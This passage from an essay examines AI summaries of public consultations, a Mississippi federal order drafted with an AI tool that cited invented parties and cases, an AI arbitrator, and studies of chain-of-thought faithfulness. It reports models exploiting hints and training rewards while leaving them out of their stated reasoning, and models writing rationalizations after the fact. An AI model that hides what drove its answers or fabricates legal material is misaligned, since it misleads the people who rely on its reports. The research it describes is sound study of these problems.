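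To study minority opinions, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new responses to each of two questions and asked people whether they thought they disagreed with most Americans. All the models represented people who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08, or about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale, when the question was whether President Trump's tariffs would help or harm the country. It was about 0.02 when the question was how AI had changed people's lives. Across all ten original questions, opinions that software flagged as unusual scored 0.036 lower on average than the rest, while randomly chosen groups showed almost no gap.

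The trained model produced these scores, not people. Its predictions correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement, although general-purpose language models did worse. When it ranked the original five models, it agreed with people least about how well summaries represented individual opinions. Some gap is also unavoidable, because a short summary that covers most opinions will resemble unusual ones less. The study included no summaries by human writers, who may neglect minorities just as much. The study is good evidence that people with unusual views should check an AI summary before relying on it, but it does not show that a civil servant would have served them better.

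Zhu and colleagues gave two models the first 500 or all 1,000 comments on each of the two questions and checked whether earlier or later comments received better coverage. They found no consistent pattern and concluded that order was not a major source of bias. They also list sensitivity to comment order among their findings, but this test does not support that.

More recent work disagrees more about how much authority these systems' output should have than about what the systems can do. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, accept that summaries often under-represent minorities, but want to use them because reading thousands of contributions would otherwise take teams of trained staff. They would keep the models out of formal decisions. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, compare such summaries to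 compasses, which can help a public find its direction but should not fix its route. They warn against using summaries to bind anyone or to justify a political outcome afterwards. For example, a minister who had already decided on a policy could order several summaries of the same comments and publish the most convenient one as the public's view.

### What smoothing over disagreement removes

Suppose a language model had summarized the Irish assembly's last ballot as broad support for access to abortion in early pregnancy, within reasonable limits. Most of the 64 per cent could have agreed with that summary, but it would have left out the 36 per cent who opposed abortion without restriction and the almost even split between supporters of a 12-week limit and a 22-week limit. The parliamentary committee would not have learned that a 12-week limit had much wider support than a later one. A summary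 of the second ballot as agreement to replace Article 40.3.3 would have left out the 39 members who wanted to delete it, whose position the committee later adopted.

A system that rewards agreement tends to produce statements like these. The Habermas Machine selects the draft that is predicted to rank highest overall among members, and people with different views can all rank a vague sentence highly. A judge writing a single judgment for colleagues who agree only on the result has the same reason to be vague. Readers learn what the members could accept, but not where they still disagreed. Someone who wants to challenge the recommendation then has no opposing argument to draw on, whereas Marshall could draw on Harlan's dissent in *Plessy*.

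A judge who signs an AI-drafted court order is at least responsible for its wording, but people whose comments a model summarizes may never see the summary. The Irish report offers a partial remedy, since Laffoy printed the 74 comments alongside her five recommendations. An AI summary could link each claim to the comments behind it and give the number of people on each side. Contributors could also see a draft and object to it, as participants did with the Habermas Machine, before officials use it. Officials could then publish the objections not accepted in the final version.

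## Rulings and awards drafted by AI and signed by people

A court order binds people as soon as a judge issues it, whereas politicians can ignore a bad AI summary of public comments. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order blocking a state law. A law clerk had drafted it with the help of Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, and the order contained invented parties, quotations and evidence. Fifteen months later an appeals court took the case away from him.

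### What the state's lawyers found

Mississippi passed House Bill 1193 in April 2025 to restrict diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. It bans compulsory diversity training, as well as courses that "promote" DEI or endorse any of eight "divisive concepts", such as the idea that people should feel guilty because of their race. Schools that break the law can lose state funding. In June the Jackson Federation of Teachers and other educators, students and parents sued, arguing that the law restricted free speech and was too vague for anyone to know what it prohibited. Wingate heard arguments on 24 June. On 20 July he issued a temporary restraining order to stop the state from enforcing the disputed sections. Such emergency orders normally last up to 28 days.

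Lawyers for the state attorney general compared the order with the case file and reported errors to Wingate within two days. The appeals court later listed the errors, which varied in seriousness, in its opinion. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes the opinion in detail.

| Invented material | What it could have affected |
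|---|---|
| Eleven plaintiffs who were never in the case, such as the Mississippi Library Association | Who stood to be harmed |
| Two officials named as defendants, though nobody had sued them in those roles | Whom the order bound |
| A claim that three institutions had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law | Whether the harm had begun |
| Four phrases attributed to the law, such as "critical race theory" | What the law bans, and how clearly |
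| Declarations from four people who do not appear in the file | The evidence of harm |
| A 1974 appeals court ruling | The legal support for the order |

Most of these errors were easy to catch because they were specific. A lawyer can check a name against the complaint and a quotation against the statute. The state had lost, so it had strong reason to look for them. The plaintiffs' lawyers had little to gain from finding faults in an order that favoured them, but they did not oppose the request for a correction.

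Wingate's corrected order still cited an invented ruling, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Vance and Bose (2025) reported the citation on 28 July, in *AI ruling?*, and said they could not find the case. Wingate did not respond to their questions, and although reporters could scrutinize the order, they could not make him answer for it. The citation stayed in place for more than a year, until the appeals judges raised it at a hearing.

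### "Clerical" errors and a letter to the Senate

Wingate replaced the order on 23 July and removed the original from public view. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, his court told the lawyers that the first version contained "clerical errors referencing improper parties and factual allegations". The state then asked him to restore the original to the docket, the court's public list of filings, and to explain what had happened. Its lawyers argued that the errors could not be dismissed as typographical and that the parties and the public were owed an explanation, according to the ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*.

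On 1 August he refused, writing that "No further explanation is warranted," according to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. He relied on a rule that lets judges correct clerical mistakes and oversights, and said the correction did not affect the substance of his ruling. A typical clerical mistake misstates what the judge decided, such as a judgment for $50,000 when he had awarded $5,000. An invented declaration is a different kind of mistake, because the order gives it as a reason for the decision.

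Christina Frohock, a law professor who studies AI in the legal system, told Vance and Bose that the public would probably never learn what had happened unless an appeals court demanded an answer. But Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate on 6 October 2025 to ask about the use of AI, and received an explanation. In a reply sent through the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) said that a clerk had used Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket, and that someone had then posted the draft by mistake before the usual checks. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and said he had dealt with the clerk's conduct.

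The letter leaves some important things unexplained. A summary of the docket should have got the parties and their declarations right. Wingate discussed the errors that the state had reported but not the nonexistent case, which remained in his corrected order. He also twice gave the wrong year in the case number when directing readers to the docket.

His new procedures are more reassuring. A second clerk must now review every draft before he sees it, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. The printing requirement would have exposed *Cousins*, because the case does not exist.

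On the day Wingate replaced his order, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion that contained fake quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Both judges told Grassley that members of their staff had used AI, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*.

### What deleting the order did to the record

Wingate said he removed the first order because a flawed draft would confuse people if it stayed on the docket, and he worried that litigants without lawyers might cite it in other cases. He pointed out that a docket entry recorded the replacement, that the clerk's office would keep a copy of the first order as its rules required, and that the state had attached another copy to one of its motions.

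This is a good reason to mark the order as withdrawn, but not to hide it, because the word "withdrawn" across every page would have warned anyone tempted to cite it. Instead, the replacement carried a filing stamp of 20 July, although Wingate had signed it on 22 July. Readers could see from the docket that he had replaced something, but not what he had changed. The state also complained that newspapers had already quoted the erroneous passages, and that the confusion would be hard to clear up without the original.

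The state's lawyers also told Wingate that the appeals court would need a complete record (Vance and Bose, 2025, *Did federal judge use AI to write order?*). When the case reached the Fifth Circuit, Judge Jerry Smith wrote in a footnote that the court was "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that the state had filed its copy (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). Without that copy, the judges could have read the state's description of the errors but could not easily have checked it.

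Judge Kurt Engelhardt, who joined Smith's opinion, had himself replaced an opinion in *Woodlands Pride* eight months earlier, but readers could still find the old one in the law reports.

### Would the order stand without the invented facts?

By the time of the appeal, a longer-lasting order had replaced the restraining order. In August 2025 Wingate held a two-day hearing at which a professor, a doctoral student and a law teacher testified for the plaintiffs. The state called no witnesses. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025) then blocked four parts of the law until the end of the case. Wingate gave some new reasons over about five pages, but he also adopted the analysis in his restraining order "by reference", which made that analysis, including the nonexistent case, part of the new decision without repeating it.

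Wingate maintained that the false material had made no difference. In his letter, he explained that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm some information, as opposed to errors in "core legal reasoning or the ultimate judgment on the merits". The plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, made the same argument before the Fifth Circuit on 31 August 2026. He agreed that the matter was serious, but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). One of the appeals judges asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*).

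Wingate and McDuff were making a claim about the actual reasons for the order, and outsiders had no good way to test it. The letter does not say when Wingate decided to grant the order or whether he had read the draft before his staff posted it. If he decided after the June hearing and then told the clerk to write it up, the invented declarations could not have influenced him, but the order was written to fit a result he had already reached. If he decided only after reading the draft, the declarations might have helped persuade him that teachers were already suffering.

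In an opinion quoted at length in the National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), Smith asked for an explanation that Wingate could have given whatever the order of events. Wingate had cut the false facts "without explaining why the order should still stand". The plaintiffs had filed genuine declarations with their request, so he could have added a page to the corrected order saying which ones showed harm and why they were enough. The state asked for an explanation on 28 July, but he refused to give one.

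McDuff had a better argument about the injunction than about the restraining order. By the time of the injunction, Wingate had heard sworn testimony and used it. One witness, James Thomas, had explained why he thought the law might cover lessons on *Of Mice and Men*. If Wingate had rewritten all his reasons and relied only on this evidence, the invented facts would have been much less relevant to the appeal. Because he adopted the earlier analysis in full, nobody could tell how much the injunction depended on that analysis.

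### The separate disagreement about the law

On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the injunction and ordered the chief judge of Wingate's district to reassign the case, partly because of the invented facts. The panel also thought Wingate had misunderstood how to judge a challenge to a whole law, which would have been enough by itself to overturn the injunction.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people who challenge a whole law on free-speech grounds must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A court must first work out everything the law covers and then compare the two kinds of applications. Engelhardt had sent *Woodlands Pride* back to the trial judge, who had not done this, and nobody suggested that AI had anything to do with the omission.

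Wingate described the *Moody* test as "supposedly necessary" and thought the plaintiffs had met it. They had named many books, subjects and student groups that were "arguably on the chopping block" and said they could think of no constitutional use of the disputed sections. The state had not convinced him otherwise. Smith replied that a list of fears "does not come close" to the comparison *Moody* requires (quoted in Stieber, 2026, *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*). He also pointed out that some of the blocked sections might only prohibit unlawful discrimination.

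Smith was less careful about who had made which mistake. He wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. Wingate's letter mentions Perplexity only in connection with the first order and does not suggest that AI wrote the injunction's passages about *Moody*. The invented plaintiffs are also weak evidence of an agenda, because they look like the result of a court failing to check a draft.

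The errors of fact mattered more to the decision to change judges, a step the Fifth Circuit rarely takes. The court first asked whether Wingate would have "substantial difficulty" setting aside views that rested on findings now known to be wrong. Smith thought an embarrassed judge would be tempted to show that he had been right. He added that sending the case back to Wingate would damage public respect for the courts, and that the benefits of a fresh start justified repeating some work. But he mentioned mistakes of law alongside the AI errors, so the opinion does not establish that invented facts alone would have led the court to reassign the case.

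Judge Catharina Haynes, the third member of the panel, joined only the final paragraph, which ordered the result, and not the part in which the other two judges accused Wingate of manipulating the law. She wrote briefly that the new judge should make sure teachers can still teach students not to discriminate. The panel was unanimous only about the outcome, although Stieber called it unanimous.

The panel spent ten pages on how the next judge should read the law, without deciding whether it is constitutional. Some of this guidance helps the plaintiffs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban*, the panel said that the law does not cover scholarship or student groups, and that teachers may still discuss Martin Luther King, the Ku Klux Klan and *Of Mice and Men*. McKenna Raney, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, welcomed this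 but called the boundaries "murky". The law was due to take effect a week after the deadline for requesting a rehearing passed or the court refused a request.

### Who answers for the draft

The panel did not punish Wingate. A judge can fine a lawyer who files invented citations or refer the lawyer to the bar, and in the same month as Wingate's order, a judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case for filing them. But nobody in the courtroom can demand an explanation from a judge, so the state's lawyers had to wait for a senator to ask for one and for an appeals court to act.

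Responsibility is harder to assign when a party's lawyer writes the order, which is common in American trial courts. A judge who has ruled for one side may ask its lawyer for a draft and then sign it. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case, a Georgia trial judge signed an order against the wife that relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently written it. The Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The judge, whose job was to check the order, received no penalty.

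Judges signed drafts written by other people long before AI existed. When a clerk's draft cites a declaration, the judge can ask where it came from and send the clerk to fetch it, and a clerk who never saw the declaration will know that. A language model can answer the same question with another fabrication, so the judge must check the case file. Wingate accepted this in principle, writing that it was his job to ensure the accuracy of every case his orders cite. His signature made him responsible for the order but did not show that he had checked it.

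### An arbitrator that drafts first

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organization that administers private disputes, built more checking into the system it introduced in November 2025. Its "AI arbitrator" handles construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on paper. The process has four main steps:

1. The AI summarizes each side's claims and evidence.
2. The parties read the summaries and correct them.
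3. The AI analyses the issues and drafts a decision, called an award, with reasons.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it.

Suppose a roofer claims $40,000 from a builder who refuses to pay because the roof leaks. If the AI's summary named a company that had nothing to do with the job, or left out the email in which the builder accepted the work, the roofer could correct it before anyone relied on it. In Mississippi, the state's lawyers could correct errors only after Wingate had issued his order.

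The second step gives much less protection against bad reasoning. The AI might get every fact right and then wrongly conclude that accepting the roof also meant accepting the leaks. The parties can make corrections only before this analysis, so the human arbitrator has to catch the mistake. She begins with a finished argument for one side, and may find it easier to look for its flaws than to work out the other side's case.

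Her review matters more because courts rarely correct an arbitrator. A US federal court can set aside an award for reasons such as corruption, evident bias or an arbitrator exceeding her powers, but not for an ordinary mistake of fact or law. Awards are also usually private. The Fifth Circuit could overturn Wingate's injunction because he had misapplied *Moody*. A builder who lost in arbitration because of equally bad legal reasoning would probably still have to pay.

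The association promotes the system as faster and cheaper than ordinary arbitration, but the time and cost figures are its own and do not show whether the human review works. A better measure would be how often arbitrators change the result in the AI's draft, compared with how often experienced arbitrators working from the papers alone would have reached a different result. Suppose the reviewers reverse two drafts in every hundred. They are catching most of the doubtful drafts if the comparison group would have decided three differently, but mostly approving what they receive if it would have decided 15 differently. The association could run this test on closed cases. It could also give the parties the AI's draft with the final award, so that they could see what the human changed.

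### Agency rules

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini models to help write regulations. If someone challenges such a rule, the existing tests should apply whether a person or a model drafted the text. A court would judge the rule on the reasons the agency published at the time and would ask, as in *State Farm*, whether those reasons fit the evidence and whether the agency overlooked an obvious alternative.

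These tests would catch an invented study more easily than an invented motive. Earl Comstock's search for a rationale for the census question left emails that the courts could read. With a language model, an official could get several rationales within a minute, without approaching another agency. The instructions to the model might then be the only evidence of what the official wanted before the reasons existed. If agencies delete them, a court will have only the finished explanation. Agencies that draft rules with AI should keep these instructions and the successive drafts in the administrative record, where a judge who suspects a pretext can order their disclosure.

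## Do stated reasons produce the decision? Tests on people and on language models

People and language models often leave out of their stated reasons something that changed their decision. Researchers can test for this by comparing decisions made with and without a piece of information. Psychologists have run such experiments on people since the 1970s, and computer scientists have run similar ones on language models since 2023. Nobody could rerun Judge Wingate's decision without the invented declarations to see whether he would still have blocked the Mississippi law.

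In the mention test, researchers change a detail that should not affect a decision, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the stated reasons mention the detail. Suppose they send the bakery application to 100 planning committees, and half of the files mention an older bakery round the corner, which the planning rules treat as irrelevant. If 30 of the 50 committees that read about the older bakery refuse the permit, and only 15 of the other 50 do, the older bakery probably caused about 15 refusals. If none of the 30 refusal notices mentions it, about half of them omit a reason that affected the decision.

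In the intervention test, researchers change the stated reasons and see whether the decision changes. They might take a committee member's draft, replace the line about vans blocking the lane with the fire service's approval, and ask the member to vote. The member should hesitate if the vans were the real reason, but will vote as before if the real reason was to protect the rival baker.

Both tests are easier to run on a language model than on a person. A committee member remembers what she wrote, but a model will continue from an edited text as if it had written the edits itself. Each committee decides only once, so researchers cannot tell which of the 30 refusals the older bakery caused. A model keeps no memory of an earlier run, so researchers can ask it the same question with and without the irrelevant fact and compare the answers.

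### People explaining their choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what a plausible reason would be. In several of the experiments they reviewed, outsiders who had only heard about the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants.

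The shoppers may still have reported something true. If they handled the stockings from left to right and the last pair felt softest, its position made it feel softer, and that softness led them to choose it. A person can accurately name one cause of a decision without knowing what produced that cause.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) got people to defend choices they had not made. Their 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. On three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at once. Including those who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. They explained the swapped choices with about as much detail and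 confidence as the real ones. One man explained his choice by saying that he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

A liking for earrings cannot have produced that man's choice. Because the explanations of real and swapped choices were so alike, a detailed and confident explanation is poor evidence that the stated reason produced the choice. The experiment does not prove, however, that people explain their real choices wrongly.

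Judges make more consequential decisions than people choosing stockings or faces, and they have training and know that others will read what they write. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case. They varied a precedent, which should have counted, and the defendant's personal characteristics, which had no legal bearing on the appeal. The characteristics had a large effect on the judges' decisions, and the precedent had no detectable effect. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the characteristics, much as the shoppers had not mentioned what influenced their choices. The size of the effect is uncertain because only about eight judges saw each version of the file.

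A duty to write reasons might still change what people decide. Katz and Zamir ask whether it keeps decision-makers closer to the legal rule, which is a separate question from whether the written reasons produced the decision.

### Hints that models use but do not mention

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before or alongside its answer. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful explanation. Each step must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the text must leave out nothing important, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition is doubtful, because a judge who reasons badly can report the bad reasoning accurately. Barez, Wu and colleagues concede that it is not a strict requirement.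 The mention test checks whether the text leaves out something important, and the intervention test checks whether the answer depends on the steps.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the mention test for chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 toward particular answers, either by giving them worked examples in which the right answer was always in the same position or by suggesting an answer. Across 13 reasoning tasks, these biases cut accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the bias.

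Both of those models are now very old. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a model changed its answer to match a hint, checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length did not indicate candour. When Chen and colleagues trained a model in settings that rewarded it for exploiting a hint, it learned to do so, but in most settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

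Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models from nine developers, all with weights that anyone can download. The models had between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Young used 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, including 198 graduate-level science questions. Each model answered first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. With the five kinds of hint that were written text, out of six in total, the models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times, in about a third of the runs.

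Young scored the chains of thought in two ways. The first used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second used software to search for telltale phrases such as "professor said", and a panel of three models to judge the chains in which the software found none.

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, per Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, per keywords and panel |
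|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's hidden data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone stole the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods differ most in cases involving a professor's opinion. A model can write that a professor favours option B, say it will work the problem out for itself, and then choose B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 may not count it, because the text presents the professor's view as playing no part. A model can therefore mention a factor without naming it as a cause. Wilbur Ross's memo could likewise have mentioned Kris Kobach's email without saying that it had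 influenced Ross.

By Claude Sonnet 4's count, individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained almost none of the variation. For example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent. In the two families where Young could compare an older model with a newer one, the newer one scored higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the gap to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Neither figure is a definitive measure of the model's faithfulness.

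Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. A model that is almost equally likely to choose either of two options can change its answer by chance, and in that case a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint is accurate. The sixth kind of hint only changed the order of the options, yet 186 switches followed it. If chance caused as many of the 650 switches that followed the claim about an earlier conversation, it would account for more than a quarter of them, and the low rate of acknowledgement would be weaker evidence that chains of thought omit what caused the answer.

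A model that leaves out a hint may not be hiding it. People can lie about a reason only if they are aware of it, and the shoppers seem not to have known that position had affected them. A hint could likewise make a model more likely to choose one option without leading it to mention the hint. Counting mentions cannot distinguish this from concealment.

### Changing the written reasoning

Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced the intervention test for chains of thought in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut a model's written reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with filler, and checked whether the answer changed. Models depended heavily on the written reasoning for some tasks but gave nearly the same answers without it on others. Larger models tended to depend on it less, perhaps because they could solve more of the questions without it.

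Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked into why tasks differ. They took a model's correct multi-step answers, changed one step in each, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Suppose a model has written that three boxes of four pencils hold 12 in total, and the researchers change the 12 to 27. The model may go back to the right numbers without comment, or point out the mistake and correct it. If it carries on with 27 and gets the wrong answer, the written step has helped to determine the result.

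The table shows how often each model followed the changed step to a wrong answer.

| Model | School maths | Exam questions | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Before any interference, Gemma correctly answered 86.5 per cent of the maths questions, 74.8 per cent of the exam questions and 57.9 per cent of the puzzles. The harder it found a type of question, the more often it followed the false step. But Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the maths questions and words in the others, so the kind of change might have explained the pattern. They therefore inserted verbal mistakes into the maths questions, and Gemma followed only 6.5 per cent of them. When they changed numbers in much harder arithmetic problems, it followed 64.5 per cent. Among the exam questions,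 which all had the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5 per cent in high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent in a subject called global facts.

Two people checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations, and their results suggest that the pattern is real but weaker than the table implies. They found that Gemma had followed the false step in none of the maths questions, 15 per cent of the exam questions and 24 per cent of the puzzles. The software had given a higher figure for the puzzles, 44 per cent, largely because it had marked some correct answers as wrong.

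On easy questions, reading the steps may reveal little about where the answer came from, since a false step usually doesn't change the answer. The steps matter more on hard questions, so it is worth checking them for mistakes. A disputed planning application is probably more like the hard questions, although every question tested had a single right answer, which a planning application may not have.

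DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the only reasoning model of the three, followed far fewer false steps on the exam questions and puzzles and did not show the same steady rise. It is also a small model, and Jia and Mu did not test any with 70 billion parameters or more. They note that their test measures only whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes how the model arrived at it. A clerk can follow a memo that someone else wrote, for example, even though it does not record her own thinking.

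### Answers that come before the reasoning

If a model has settled on an answer before it writes any reasons, researchers may be able to find that answer in its internal state. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for it in five non-reasoning models from 2024, which belonged to the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 1.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from a few premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport was plausible.

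A model's internal state at any point is a long list of numbers. For each kind of question, the researchers recorded this list just before the model began to reason. They subtracted the average of the lists that preceded a no from the average of those that preceded a yes, which gave a direction pointing from no towards yes. They then scored new questions by how closely the model's state aligned with that direction.

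The score predicted the final answer very well for anachronisms and social questions. Given one question that the model would answer yes and one that it would answer no, the yes question had the higher score at least 98 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was 81 to 96 per cent for sport and only 69 to 88 per cent for the logic questions, where writing out the reasoning generally improved accuracy most. This fits Jia and Mu's finding that written steps matter more when a model cannot get the answer without them.

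The direction could predict the answer without affecting it. The researchers therefore added a multiple of the direction to the model's state while it wrote, to push it towards the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly. This changed answers more often than equally large pushes in random directions. Random pushes often changed up to half the answers, about as many as one would expect if the model were guessing.

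The reasons changed along with the answers, but the new reasons did not always make sense. In one model's explanation, the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, which supported its new answer about a free throw. In another's, limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, yet the conclusion was that "limes is the cheapest" was implausible. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify a sample of 200 changed answers. It classified 47 as having false premises but a valid conclusion (as in the Messi example), 40 as having true premises but an invalid conclusion, and 108 as having both faults. More than half of the sample was therefore bad reasoning rather than neat rationalization.

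The steering experiment has a weakness that the researchers acknowledge. They kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so they may have changed the answer directly rather than an earlier decision. With a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, they could still predict answers to the anachronism questions but had much less success with the others, and steering had almost no effect on any of them. They suspect that such models work out more of the answer while writing their reasoning. The evidence that models settle on an answer before writing their reasoning is therefore good for small models from 2024 and weak for the kind of model that companies now sell.

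A model that settles on an answer early may also change it easily when given a complete argument for the other side. On the anachronism questions, replacing the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis changed no more than 14 per cent of the answers, so the models rarely needed the reasoning to reach them. Replacing it with an argument for the opposite answer changed 52 to 78 per cent. Jia and Mu found that Gemma usually ignored a false step in its reasoning on an easy question, but they changed only one step and let the model write the rest.

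To produce training material, developers sometimes give a model a question with its known answer and have it write reasoning that connects the two, much as a clerk drafts an opinion for a judge who has already decided. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how far the known answer shaped such reasoning in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model with 4 billion parameters. At each point in the text, they compared the model's uncertainty about the next word with and without the answer in view. If seeing the answer makes the next word much easier to predict, the answer is influencing the text.

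Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of words from the answer that appeared in the reasoning, but it increased the answer's influence on the text. The researchers compare this to people who are told not to think of something and must keep it in mind to avoid it, although their measurements do not establish that anything similar happens in a model. It worked better to have the model write an abstract outline first, with steps such as "calculate the ratio" and no figures, and then fill it in. The failed remedy is more useful to anyone reading a finished justification, because it shows that a text can depend more on its conclusion while showing fewer signs of having started from it.

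Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, removed concepts from inside five models of 1.7 billion to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept, such as academic terms about cultural heritage. They had each model answer a question twice, once directly and once after reasoning. They then identified the features that were active both times when the model gave its answer, and removed them from the direct run.

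They measured the effect as

Δp = (probability of the answer before removal) − (probability of the answer after removal).

If removing the shared features cuts the probability of an answer from 0.9 to 0.3, then Δp is 0.6, and the direct answer depended heavily on those features. Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap between the two runs barely predicted how much the shared features affected the answer. Knowing that a question had above-average overlap raised the chance of an above-average effect only from 50 to 54 per cent.

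When Gemma 2 9B answered a question about preserving Chinese folk art, some of the features that mattered matched points in its chain of thought but others were absent, so the text was at best a partial account. Within a model family, larger models generally showed larger effects, which Wang and colleagues interpret as greater faithfulness. Lanham's team had found the opposite trend in a different test, where "faithfulness" had a somewhat different meaning.

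A large Δp also does not rule out rationalization. If a model settled on an answer at once and then wrote reasons to fit it, the concepts behind the answer would be active in both runs, and removing them would lower the answer's probability. Wang and colleagues also used only questions on which the direct answer and the reasoned answer agreed, so they excluded every case in which reasoning had changed the model's answer. Their test can show that a model relies on the same concepts with and without reasoning, but not that the reasoning contributed anything.

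### Models that judge between advocates

The questions in these experiments mostly had right answers, whereas courts and committees often decide cases on which competent people disagree. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 such cases, five each from US federal appeals courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Each case had at least one dissenting judge. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote a total of 1,200 arguments. Twenty model judges, which were various models at different reasoning settings, then read pairs of opposing arguments and decided which party should win.

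The researchers assigned the advocates to the two sides at random. If the judges ignored the quality of the advocacy, each advocate would win about half the time, whatever the merits of the cases. The researchers measured persuadability as the distance between an advocate's win rate and one half. If an advocate wins 75 of 100 cases against another, the score is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

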